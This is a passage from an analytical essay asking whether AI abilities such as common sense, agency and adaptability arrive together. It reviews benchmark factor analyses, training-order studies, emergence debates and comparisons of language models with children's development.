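Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities has a similar weakness. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests turned negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concluded that gains in one direction come at the expense of another. But when five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, which alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, at 0.59, and primary-school arithmetic with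 programming, at 0.53.

### One number for every model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses the regularity to put models on a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks with a formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and the expected score is

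1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore get half the marks. The method can compare models that never took the same tests, which is useful because developers keep replacing old benchmarks with new ones. But it assumes that capability has a single dimension, so the index isn't evidence that it does.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. After removing the general component, he found that the next one separated models that were relatively good at agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps) and relatively poor at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, hence the title. So agency mostly rises with other abilities, but a developer can evidently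 push it somewhat ahead or let it lag.

### Where common sense, agency and adaptability come in

Most of the tests in these studies measure academic knowledge, mathematics and programming. A general factor drawn from them is weak evidence about common sense, agency and adaptability unless tests of those abilities also load on it.

There is some direct evidence on agency, because two of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed require a model to act. Terminal-Bench sets realistic jobs in a computer's command line, and τ-Bench has the model use tools while helping a user in conversation. Their loadings on the single factor are 0.83 and 0.82, within the range of the question-and-answer tests. If that factor fully explained how scores correlate, Terminal-Bench and the graduate science questions would correlate at about 0.79 (the product of their loadings). These loadings are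 the best support for the package view in the factor studies, although both benchmarks set short, bounded tasks, unlike running a household for a month.

Common sense and formal reasoning seem to be more loosely connected than most pairs of skills. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. The lowest, 0.42, was between WinoGrande, a set of everyday pronoun puzzles, and competition mathematics. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern in a much larger study of 4,395 models and 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation was 0.64, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and solving a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. Some of the looseness may be noise, though, because the logic puzzle has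 two possible answers and a model that guesses will be right half the time.

Adaptability is the hardest of the three to find in the data. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing cell. In a spatial memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and gets no credit for opening a box already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the sorting rule changes without warning and the test-taker has to notice from the feedback. Card sorting and Raven's matrices come close to testing the quick-learning half of adaptability, although a model can see the whole history of the game and never needs to retain anything.

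Models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of the matrices correlated with those averages at only 0.09. On the picture version, GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, got 28% right, while the open-weight models GLM 4.6V and Qwen3-VL got 36% and 49%. People average 81%. But when the researchers replaced the pictures with strings of characters, GPT-5 scored 54% on the multiple-choice version, and the nine people who tried it averaged 43%.

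Only ten models took these tests, so the figures are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The failure also seems to involve vision at least as much as reasoning, which is consistent with the errors on Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Still, a model can evidently be near the top of the general ranking and near the middle on a particular test of abstract reasoning. Scores on the picture matrices did, however, correlate strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but that figure comes from six models, one of which scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as any of the others.

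The factor studies do not cover the retention half of adaptability, and their method would tend to hide a lack of it. Suppose a researcher adds a test of whether a model still has a skill weeks after learning it in conversation, and every model scores zero because its weights have not changed. Because the scores do not vary, the analyst cannot standardise them and has to leave the test out. The general factor would look as strong as before, so an ability that every model completely lacks would not weaken the evidence that abilities go together.

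### Does a shared factor mean a shared cause?

Krakauer distinguishes the claim that a single dimension summarises the scores from the claim that a single capacity in the test-taker produces them. The word "intelligence" tends to blur the two. The first claim only describes the scores, while psychologists have disputed the second for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson anticipated Hanson's point about shared tools by showing that tests correlate positively whenever they draw on overlapping samples of many small, independent abilities. More recently, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that abilities which help each other grow will also become correlated, even if they start out separate. Finding a general factor is therefore not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

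Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluators don't need to assume the inner capacity exists. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, which anyone can estimate without assuming a hidden trait. They also point out that models rank differently on ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence against a common ability, since voters may reward tone and layout as well as competence. But their main argument does not depend on these rankings, and it means that supporters of the package view need some other reason to believe in a shared cause.

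AI scores also correlate for reasons that have little to do with how abilities are built, most obviously because later models are better at nearly everything. If a group of people aged from 4 to 25 took a series of tests, their vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because children improve at all three as they grow up. A table that runs from the chatbots of 2023 to the reasoning models of 2025 has the same problem. To correct for it, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model stood above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so progress over time explains only part of the factor.

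Model size has a similar effect. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of weights predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in his own dominant factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so he goes too far in concluding that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. However, the number of weights doesn't capture the amount and quality of a model's training text, and a better measure of the resources that go into a model might lower the correlation further. Many of the leaderboard's thousands of entries are also adapted versions of the same few base models, so there are far fewer independent cases than entries.

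The effect of shared training data is harder to subtract. Developers train nearly all language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that absorbs more of it will know more about chemistry, Python and kitchens. That breadth would produce a general factor, but abilities that text teaches poorly might not improve with the rest. The choice of tests adds to the effect, because developers work to improve on popular benchmarks and benchmark designers favour questions with short, checkable answers. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% figure partly as a sign that standard benchmarks are redundant.

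Saturation, by contrast, weakens the correlations between tests. Once the leading models all score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and owe much to chance or faulty questions, so the test stops correlating with others. The general factor can therefore weaken because the old tests have become too easy, even while the abilities behind them continue to improve together. Because these distortions act in both directions, the exact percentages are not very reliable. On average, though, the tests still correlate positively after researchers correct for release date and model size, at least among the tests they used.

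### Perfect correlation, different dates

Suppose the most favourable case for the package view were true, and one general capability *G* fully determined three abilities, with no noise at all. Let *G* start at 0 and rise by 10 a year, let 100 be the human level on each ability, and let the abilities depend on *G* as follows:

- *A* = 40 + 2*G*
- *B* = 10 + 1.5*G*
- *C* = 1.25*G*

| Year | *G* | *A* | *B* | *C* |
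|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | **100** | 55 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 160 | **100** | 75 |
| 8 | 80 | 200 | 130 | **100** |

Every pair of abilities has a correlation of exactly 1, and the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. But *A* reaches the human level in year 3, *B* in year 6 and *C* in year 8, by which time *A* is at twice the human level.

The factor analysis misses these gaps because it starts by standardizing the columns. Subtracting each column's average removes the starting points (40, 10 and 0), and dividing by each column's spread removes the rates (2, 1.5 and 1.25), which leaves three identical columns. But the arrival dates depend on both the starting points and the rates. An ability that starts at *a* and gains *b* for each point of *G* reaches 100 in year (100 − *a*) / (10*b*), which can't be calculated from a table of correlations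 because the table contains neither *a* nor *b*.

Real benchmarks differ in both respects. In Krakauer's data, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by about 9 percentage points a year while scores on competition mathematics rose by about 34, although the two correlate strongly. Kearns found a similar pattern across model sizes. When he included size in his analysis, he found three main factors instead of one dominant one, and all three improved with size. Simple counting and reading of formulas began to improve in fairly small models. Logical deduction, sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes came later, and keeping track of a situation over many steps appeared mostly in the largest models. The three-factor account is tentative, because its advantage in predicting scores on unseen tasks was not statistically significant, but it shows how abilities can all improve with size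 and still emerge at different sizes. Epoch's formula also allows abilities to emerge at different points, since every benchmark has its own difficulty.

Low correlations between abilities would not rule out their arriving together either. Two unrelated research programmes could bring two abilities to human level in the same month by coincidence, or because one developer funded both. So the general factor neither establishes nor refutes the package view.

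If abilities follow a common *G*, faster progress in *G* shortens the time between their arrivals. *A* and *C* arrive five years apart when *G* rises by 10 a year, but only one year apart when it rises by 50. Someone who expects very fast progress could therefore accept that the abilities arrive in sequence and still expect the whole sequence to be short. Whether that is right depends on how far each ability is from the human level now and how quickly it improves as *G* rises. Researchers can find this out only by testing each ability against people.

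## In what order do language models learn skills during training?

Correlations between finished models don't show the order in which they learned skills, but researchers can observe it within a single training run. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, and anyone can give every copy the same test. Models of different sizes and designs learn simple text skills in much the same order. They learn to copy a string of letters first, then to turn "run" into "running", and later to work through arithmetic in several steps. This order depends partly on how neural networks learn and partly on how often each skill helps to predict text.

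### Simple patterns come first

Pretraining starts from small random weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes them step by step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. Networks trained this way tend to find simple solutions first and add complexity later, which is called simplicity bias.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show mathematically how this can happen. They call a solution simple if a network with few units could carry it out. In a language model, the units include attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. In the easiest case they analyse, each pattern in the data makes some combination of weights grow exponentially, and the growth is faster when the pattern links the input more strongly to the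 right answer. Suppose one pattern is twice as strong as another and the weight combinations for both start at a size of 0.001. When the stronger pattern's combination reaches 1, the other is only about 0.03, so the network behaves as if it had learned only the first pattern. The loss drops, levels off while the weaker pattern's combination grows, and then drops again.

The network learns equally strong patterns together, so the order depends on the data as well as on the network. It also depends on the starting weights, because the same network designs can learn without plateaus from a different starting point. Zhang and colleagues worked out these dynamics only for two-layer networks. Large language models have dozens of layers, so the account is only suggestive for them.

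Simplicity bias can also keep a network from ever learning the complex solution, because a complex skill follows a simple one only if the simple one leaves some errors to correct. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature alone. Scrambling it reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but scrambling the complex features did not lower it.

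In language, the simplest useful pattern is how common each word is. Next come short sequences, such as the high chance of "York" after "New". Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers, the design behind most language models, and two rival designs called Mamba and RWKV. All of them went through the same three phases:

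1. Their predictions come to follow word frequency.
2. Frequency loses influence, and five-word sequences gain it.
3. Both influences level off.

At the peak of the first phase, a formula based only on word frequency, five-word sequences and how close a word's meaning is to its context accounted for 86–98% of the variance in the models' predictions. After the earliest steps of training, it always accounted for at least half. Larger models generally entered the phases earlier in one model family and later in another.

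Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting words may determine these phases, regardless of the network's design. The evidence is good for transformers but thin for Mamba and RWKV, because the models they tested of those designs had fewer than 170 million weights and trained on little text.

### The beginnings of in-context learning

After a model has learned common sequences from its training data, it can begin to pick up new ones from its input. It does so partly with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story introduces a character called Orla Venn, an induction head makes "Venn" a likely continuation the next time "Orla" appears, even if that name never occurred in the training data.

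*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who found induction heads in many language models and observed that they form abruptly during training. Michaelov and colleagues cite two other studies in which these heads formed only after the model had learned to predict short sequences from its training data. Researchers think induction heads contribute a great deal to in-context learning, though other parts of the network also play a role.

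Language models therefore seem to develop a primitive form of quick learning, which is one half of adaptability, early in pretraining, before they acquire most factual knowledge and arithmetic. However, they don't lastingly retain what they learn this way.

### Learning the most useful skills first

The order depends on how often a skill is needed as well as how simple it is, because a model gains more from learning a skill it needs in every paragraph than one it needs once in a million pages. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues builds on this idea by assuming that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks. One piece might be a fact, and another might be a rule for continuing a numbered list. In this theory, a well-trained network learns the pieces in order of how much they reduce the loss, starting with the most useful.

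The model then assumes that a few skills are needed constantly and a great many are needed rarely. If *k* is a skill's place in the ranking, the share of predictions that depend on it is

*p*(*k*) ∝ *k*^−(*α*+1),

where *α* is a positive number. With *α* = 0.4, for example, text calls on the hundredth skill about 630 times less often than on the first. Each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A network that has learned the first *n* skills therefore still pays for all the later ones, and adding up *k*^−(*α*+1) over every *k* above *n* gives a total that shrinks roughly as

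*n*^−*α*.

The network learns each skill in a jump, but the overall loss falls smoothly because there are many small jumps at different times.

By the same reasoning, how far a network gets through this order depends on its size and training data. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, a network with ten times as many weights can hold ten times as many skills. But if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it must read more text to learn a rarer one, so with *α* = 0.4, ten times the data gives only about five times as many skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the model to study training on limited text, adds that rereading the same text does not create new rare skills.

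Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each subtask, a small network had to classify the sum of three particular binary digits as odd or even. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Its loss on each one stayed flat and then dropped, while its average loss across all subtasks fell smoothly, as the theory requires.

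The evidence from real language models is much weaker. In the Pythia family, a set of open models built for research, the loss followed a power law with *α* of about 0.083 for the six smallest models but not for the seventh and largest. A few predictions improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if they draw on many skills at once. The researchers also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to depend on the same weights. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

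Another doubtful assumption is that the skills are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which one skill starts to improve when the previous one is complete. The quantization model usually predicts a slower fall in loss during training than researchers observe. The Domino model seems to fit the published results better, although the paper does not claim that this model fully describes them.

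If something like the quantization model is right, the order in which pretraining produces abilities depends on how often each one helps to predict the training text. This order need not match what people find easy or important. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating that frequency. Text contains far more everyday knowledge than records of month-long projects, so by this reasoning common sense should start to improve well before agency does.

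### The implicit curriculum

The most direct evidence on the order comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its central claim, the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, is that during pretraining, models learn skills in a stable order that nobody designed, that this order is similar across models, and that models learn combinations of skills after the individual skills.

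To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks included copying a random string, making a noun plural and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chained simple operations, such as giving the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters. The researchers tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 checkpoints of each. The checkpoints covered at most the first trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of a word). A task's emergence point was the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

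They then calculated a rank correlation for each pair of models, which is 1 if the two learned the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs from ten models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The lowest was between a 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model, which differ greatly in size and come from different generations. Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size, had a correlation of 0.87, even though one was trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with a lot of computer code.

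The broad order was as follows.

| Stage | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying | "gTpigTHK" → "gTpigTHK" |
| Early | Simple operations on letters, working out who a pronoun refers to, finding a fact in a passage | "b" → "B" |
| Middle | Changing the form of a word | "child" → "children" |
| Later | Logic, translation and simple world knowledge | "Afghanistan" → "Kabul" |
| Latest | Arithmetic in several steps and more complex reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, multiply by 4 → 28 |

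Copying an unfamiliar string is what an induction head does, so the early appearance of this skill fits the account of in-context learning. However, the testing method may exaggerate the gap, because the models had to learn what each task required from examples in the prompt. A model that could not learn in context would have failed even if its weights already linked Afghanistan to Kabul.

The results for composite tasks are less consistent. The composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before only one of them in 19 (a weak inversion), and before both in three (a strong inversion). If the order were random and there were no ties, each outcome would occur in about a third of cases, or about 25. The predicted order is therefore far more common than chance would make it, but it does not always hold.

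Some of that tendency comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors. It gets both right only about 72% of the time, so both simple tasks have passed the 80% mark and the composite has not. The composite would emerge later even if the model had nothing more to learn about combining the operations.

All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter. The simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions ask for the first letter of a single word. This mismatch may explain the inversions, because the simple task may be harder than the step the composite tasks need. Liu and colleagues also say that their dependencies describe how they built the tasks and that the network may divide the work differently, so a task that looks like a component to a person may not be one for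 the network.

The agreement between models also depends on how emergence is defined. With a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, the mean correlation across 36 pairs of models was 0.86. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, which a task passes when accuracy reaches a given fraction of the model's own best score on that task. Across the same number of pairs, the mean correlation fell to 0.53 with the threshold at half of the best score and to 0.50 with it at 80%, and some pairs showed almost no agreement.

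They argue that the relative measure is misleading, because a weak model whose best score is 10% "masters" the task at 5%. That objection is fair, but the fixed bar is also biased, because it depends on both when a model learns a task and how well it eventually does the task. If two skills improve in step, one towards 100% and the other towards 82%, the first passes 80% much sooner. Tasks that a model never masters also count as emerging last, so some of the agreement between models only reflects which tasks are too hard for them. The safest reading is that tasks become feasible in a similar order across models. That order is also more relevant to when AI will reach human level, because human level is a fixed bar.

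Finally, the researchers recorded each model's average internal activity while it answered each task correctly. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves, and they could predict the curve of a held-out composite task from this similarity alone. The predictions accounted for 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the typical error rose in every model, by 13.5 percentage points on average. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts do not supply, which is weak evidence for a general skill of combining operations.

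### From text exercises to common sense, agency and adaptability

A stable order among these 91 tasks is weak evidence about the order of the three abilities, because the tasks cover the abilities unevenly. A few items test common sense, such as working out what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it was too big. The tasks all involve in-context learning but not lasting learning.

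None of the tasks test agency. Each has a short prompt and a short answer, so the model never has to choose an action, see what happens and change course. Three-step arithmetic slightly resembles a plan, but the only possible errors are in the calculation.

The models are also small by current standards, and the study followed them only through pretraining. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which could improve some skills much more than others. The 80% threshold does not represent human performance, since a literate adult copies eight letters correctly nearly every time. Comparing this order with the one in which children learn would require data on children.

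These limits mostly concern how far the results generalize. Within their range, the results count against the strongest version of the idea that abilities arrive together, which says that a single learning method should raise every ability past a given level at the same time. A single network, trained with one method on one body of text, learned to copy early and to do multistep arithmetic much later.

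### Do skills appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, started to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights and managed four or five digits only at 175 billion. Models did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion weights. These sizes are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower them. Researchers still disagree about whether the jumps were real, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested.

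In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument as being that pass-or-fail scores can make smooth progress look abrupt. This happens with runs of 16 exam questions. The effect is also large for a ten-step task if every step must be right and the model makes errors at random and never corrects them.

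| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on each step rises by 19 percentage points, and success on the whole task rises by almost 80. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, small models were assigning better probabilities to the right answers while their accuracy stayed close to chance.

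However, the scoring rule does not explain everything. Some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, where each question has a single answer and no chain of steps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two such tests, one in English and one in Chinese, with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Such a threshold does not imply a sudden jump, because scores can rise gradually once a model has passed it.

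Some thresholds come from the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing how the puzzle is scored would not enable a shallower network to solve it. In other cases, gradual learning comes before a sudden improvement. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks slowly built up the internal features they needed while still performing poorly, then abruptly mastered the whole task.

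Some jumps are therefore real thresholds and others are artefacts, so each claimed jump needs its own check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, subsets of questions and prompt wordings, and if someone can find a mechanism behind it. Induction heads are a good candidate by the last standard.

Several skills could also improve suddenly together if they share a cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues which concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If that is right, one improvement in in-context learning could make a model capable of many tasks at about the same time. The package view needs shared causes like this. But the model would gain only those tasks for which it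 already had the other ingredients. In the quantization model, performance on a task improves abruptly if the skills it needs are close together in the ranking, and gradually if they are far apart.

Compounding errors matter most for agency. To finish a ten-step task half the time without correcting any mistakes, a model needs about 93.3% accuracy on each step. For a hundred-step task, it needs about 99.3%. A model could therefore look competent at each step of a job long before it could complete the whole job, even if agency required no ability beyond getting the steps right. A model that can correct its mistakes can succeed with much lower accuracy on each step, so recovering from errors is at least as important for long tasks as avoiding them.

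## Do AI systems acquire abilities in the same order as humans?

Small language models have passed a few grammar milestones in the same order as children. On tasks with pictures, the order looks closer to the reverse, because models that did well on college-level questions have failed to keep track of a hidden ball or follow a line through a tangle. But most of the picture studies compare models with adults, not with children of different ages, so they are better evidence that models have uneven abilities than that models acquire them in reverse order.

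### Grammar

Children first say simple sentences, then ask questions, and later put one clause inside another. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested whether language models learn in the same order. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the same small collection of Wikipedia text. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Every 100 training steps, the researchers ran 96 tests made up of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A copy got a pair right if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

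By the end of training, all the copies scored above chance on 64 of the tests, and they had learned those skills in similar orders. The average correlation between two copies' orders was 0.74, close to the 0.81 that Liu and colleagues later found among larger and more varied models.

For the children, Evanson and colleagues used an earlier study by Naama Friedmann and colleagues, who had collected samples of speech at home from 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged between 18 months and almost six years. A child counted as having learned a structure if it turned up in the sample, which was about 150 utterances long. Only three of the structures closely matched one of the models' tests:

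1. simple sentences ("The boy sang")
2. questions ("What sound does a cow make?")
3. relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang")

Children acquire them in that order, and so did 46 of the 48 copies.

Three structures can be learned in six orders, and Evanson and colleagues calculated that the chance of so many copies matching the children by luck was about 10⁻³⁶. That calculation treats the copies as independent, but they had the same design and read the same text, so whatever fixed the order in one copy probably fixed it in the others. The study is closer to a single comparison, which had a one-in-six chance of matching by luck.

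Outside these three structures, the models' order was sometimes strange. In one set of tests, matching subject and verb in a simple sentence was among the last skills the copies learned, while handling long, complicated questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that their measure produced these results. They counted a skill as learned once a copy reached 90% of its final accuracy, so a copy that never became good at a skill could reach that mark early by chance. The relative thresholds in Liu and colleagues' study had the same weakness.

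The copies also reached the last of the three milestones by a shortcut. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching it to the nearest noun, "lady", instead of to the subject. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", the same shortcut wrongly gives "are". On sentences with relative clauses, the copies did no better than chance when matching the nearest noun gave the wrong verb. A larger GPT-2, trained on about 220 times as much text, got more than 75% of such sentences right.

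The copies also learned skills in parallel, rather than mastering simple sentences before starting to improve at relative clauses. Performance improved on 95% of the tests within the first 300 steps, with the late skills improving more slowly. Children may or may not differ in this, since a speech sample shows whether a child produced a structure but not whether the child had partly learned it.

Evanson and colleagues could not tell whether frequency or complexity explains the shared order, because simple sentences are both more common and less complex than relative clauses. If frequency explains it, children and models learn structures in the same order because they are exposed to similar language. There would then be little reason to expect the same order in what they learn about objects, which children learn about by looking and touching.

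There are signs that AI models' success with grammar does not carry over to understanding the physical world. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that BabyLM, a project begun in 2023, trained models on about as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered and found that they could learn syntax from it. Researchers have not achieved the same for physical understanding. A newer challenge, EgoBabyVLM, uses about a thousand hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of babies and young children, and leading models did worse than expected on this untidy footage.

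### Objects and other people

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of early abilities. Its test, CoreCognition, uses 1,503 questions about pictures and short videos to cover 12 abilities, each assigned to one of Piaget's stages of child development. For example, one question tests object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight). Someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

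The researchers tested 230 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores below are historical. They include scores for GPT-4o and o1, two of OpenAI's leading models of 2024.

| Piaget's stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infancy | Telling where one object ends and another begins | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Infancy | Object permanence | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Middle childhood | Working out what another person can see | 92% | 43% | 55% |
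| Middle childhood | Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Adolescence | Working out what another person wants | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Adolescence | Mechanical reasoning | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Adolescence | Tool use | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are good at the abilities humans develop late and poor at those they develop early, but the averages across all 12 abilities fit that conclusion only roughly. GPT-4o scored about 13 percentage points below people on the five infant abilities, 29 points below on the four from middle childhood, and less than one point below on the three from adolescence. o1 scored 14 points below, 15 points below and 3 points above. If the human order were truly reversed, the models would be furthest behind on the infant abilities. GPT-4o was furthest behind on the middle-childhood abilities, and o1 was about equally far behind on both groups.

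The reversal also depends on how the researchers assigned abilities to stages. They placed both tool use and understanding what other people want in adolescence. But Piaget's infants use simple tools before they are two, and psychologists consider a grasp of other agents part of infants' core knowledge. If these two abilities moved to an earlier stage, the models' best scores would no longer be on late abilities, and most of the apparent reversal would disappear. Li and colleagues could reasonably defend the late placement because their questions test more advanced forms of both abilities. By the same reasoning, the object permanence they test should also count as a later ability, since following a ball through a shuffle is much harder than expecting it to still exist.

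Some models have a different profile. Of the 30 entries the paper scores separately, seven got only 24–35% right on questions about what another person wants but 55–83% on questions about what another person can see. The other 23 got 52–88% on wants and 25–55% on seeing. Most of the seven are small or medium-sized open models that reason step by step. The split may come from the models or from how the researchers ran and scored them, but either way it is hard to reconcile with all models following a single order, even a reversed one.

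Accuracy rose significantly less with model size on seven of the nine abilities from infancy and middle childhood than on the three that humans acquire later, and it fell with size on working out what another person can see. Reasoning models did not differ significantly from their ordinary counterparts on ten of the 12 abilities. The results for size are stronger evidence than the scores themselves that the abilities arrive separately, because they mean that building bigger versions of those models would have widened the gap between some abilities.

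### Do the late abilities need the early ones?

Psychologists usually think that children's later skills build on earlier ones. If that were true of AI, a model could hardly be excellent at tool use and very poor at object permanence. When a model's test results show this pattern, either the tests do not measure the skills they are named after, or AI can reach the later skills by another route.

Li and colleagues used correlations between abilities to test whether later abilities depend on earlier ones, and their results seem to conflict. Object permanence, continuity and spatial understanding correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. The researchers take this as a sign that models lack the foundations that support later skills in humans. Yet most of the 12 abilities strongly predicted the same models' scores on 26 public benchmarks, which the researchers take as support for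 the view that core knowledge is essential to higher abilities.

I doubt that either result is strong evidence about whether some abilities depend on others. A better model tends to do better on most tests, so object permanence would predict benchmark scores even if it contributed nothing to them. The weak correlations could come from mixing different groups of models. If the seven unusual models are typical of a larger group, combining that group with the others would lower the correlation between two abilities that rise together within each group. Noise would lower it further, because each ability is tested with only about 125 questions.

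An experiment could settle this question better than correlations can. Li and colleagues suggest teaching models core knowledge before large-scale pretraining. If the models then learned later skills faster than otherwise identical models, that would be good evidence that those skills build on core knowledge. Otherwise, a non-human route would look more plausible.

One of the paper's questions shows a photograph of a bridge that looks narrower in the distance, and the right answer is that the bridge does not really narrow. A model might work this out from the picture, or it might have learned that this is the usual answer to such questions. To distinguish between these possibilities, Li and colleagues made 45 pairs of items with the same question but opposite right answers, a method they call concept hacking. A model that understands the scene should get both versions right, while one that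 relies on familiar associations should get only the original right.

Most models beat chance on both versions of the questions but scored below people. People did about equally well on the two versions, but almost no model did. GPT-4o was among the models that scored high on the original questions and below chance on the altered ones, so its scores on the originals probably overstate its understanding. The paper's claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts is less convincing, because it reports no straightforward relation between model size and the effect of the alterations.

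Shortcuts might explain the high scores on abilities humans develop late more than the low scores on early ones. If GPT-4o got 97% on tool use mainly by associating hammers with nails, part of the reversal is an illusion. Forty-five pairs, or about four per ability, are too few to tell.

### Tests of basic vision since 2025

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced BabyVision, a test that, unlike CoreCognition, includes a comparison with children. Its 388 questions involve tasks such as matching a figure to its shadow, following a line through crossings and counting the blocks in a stack. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%.

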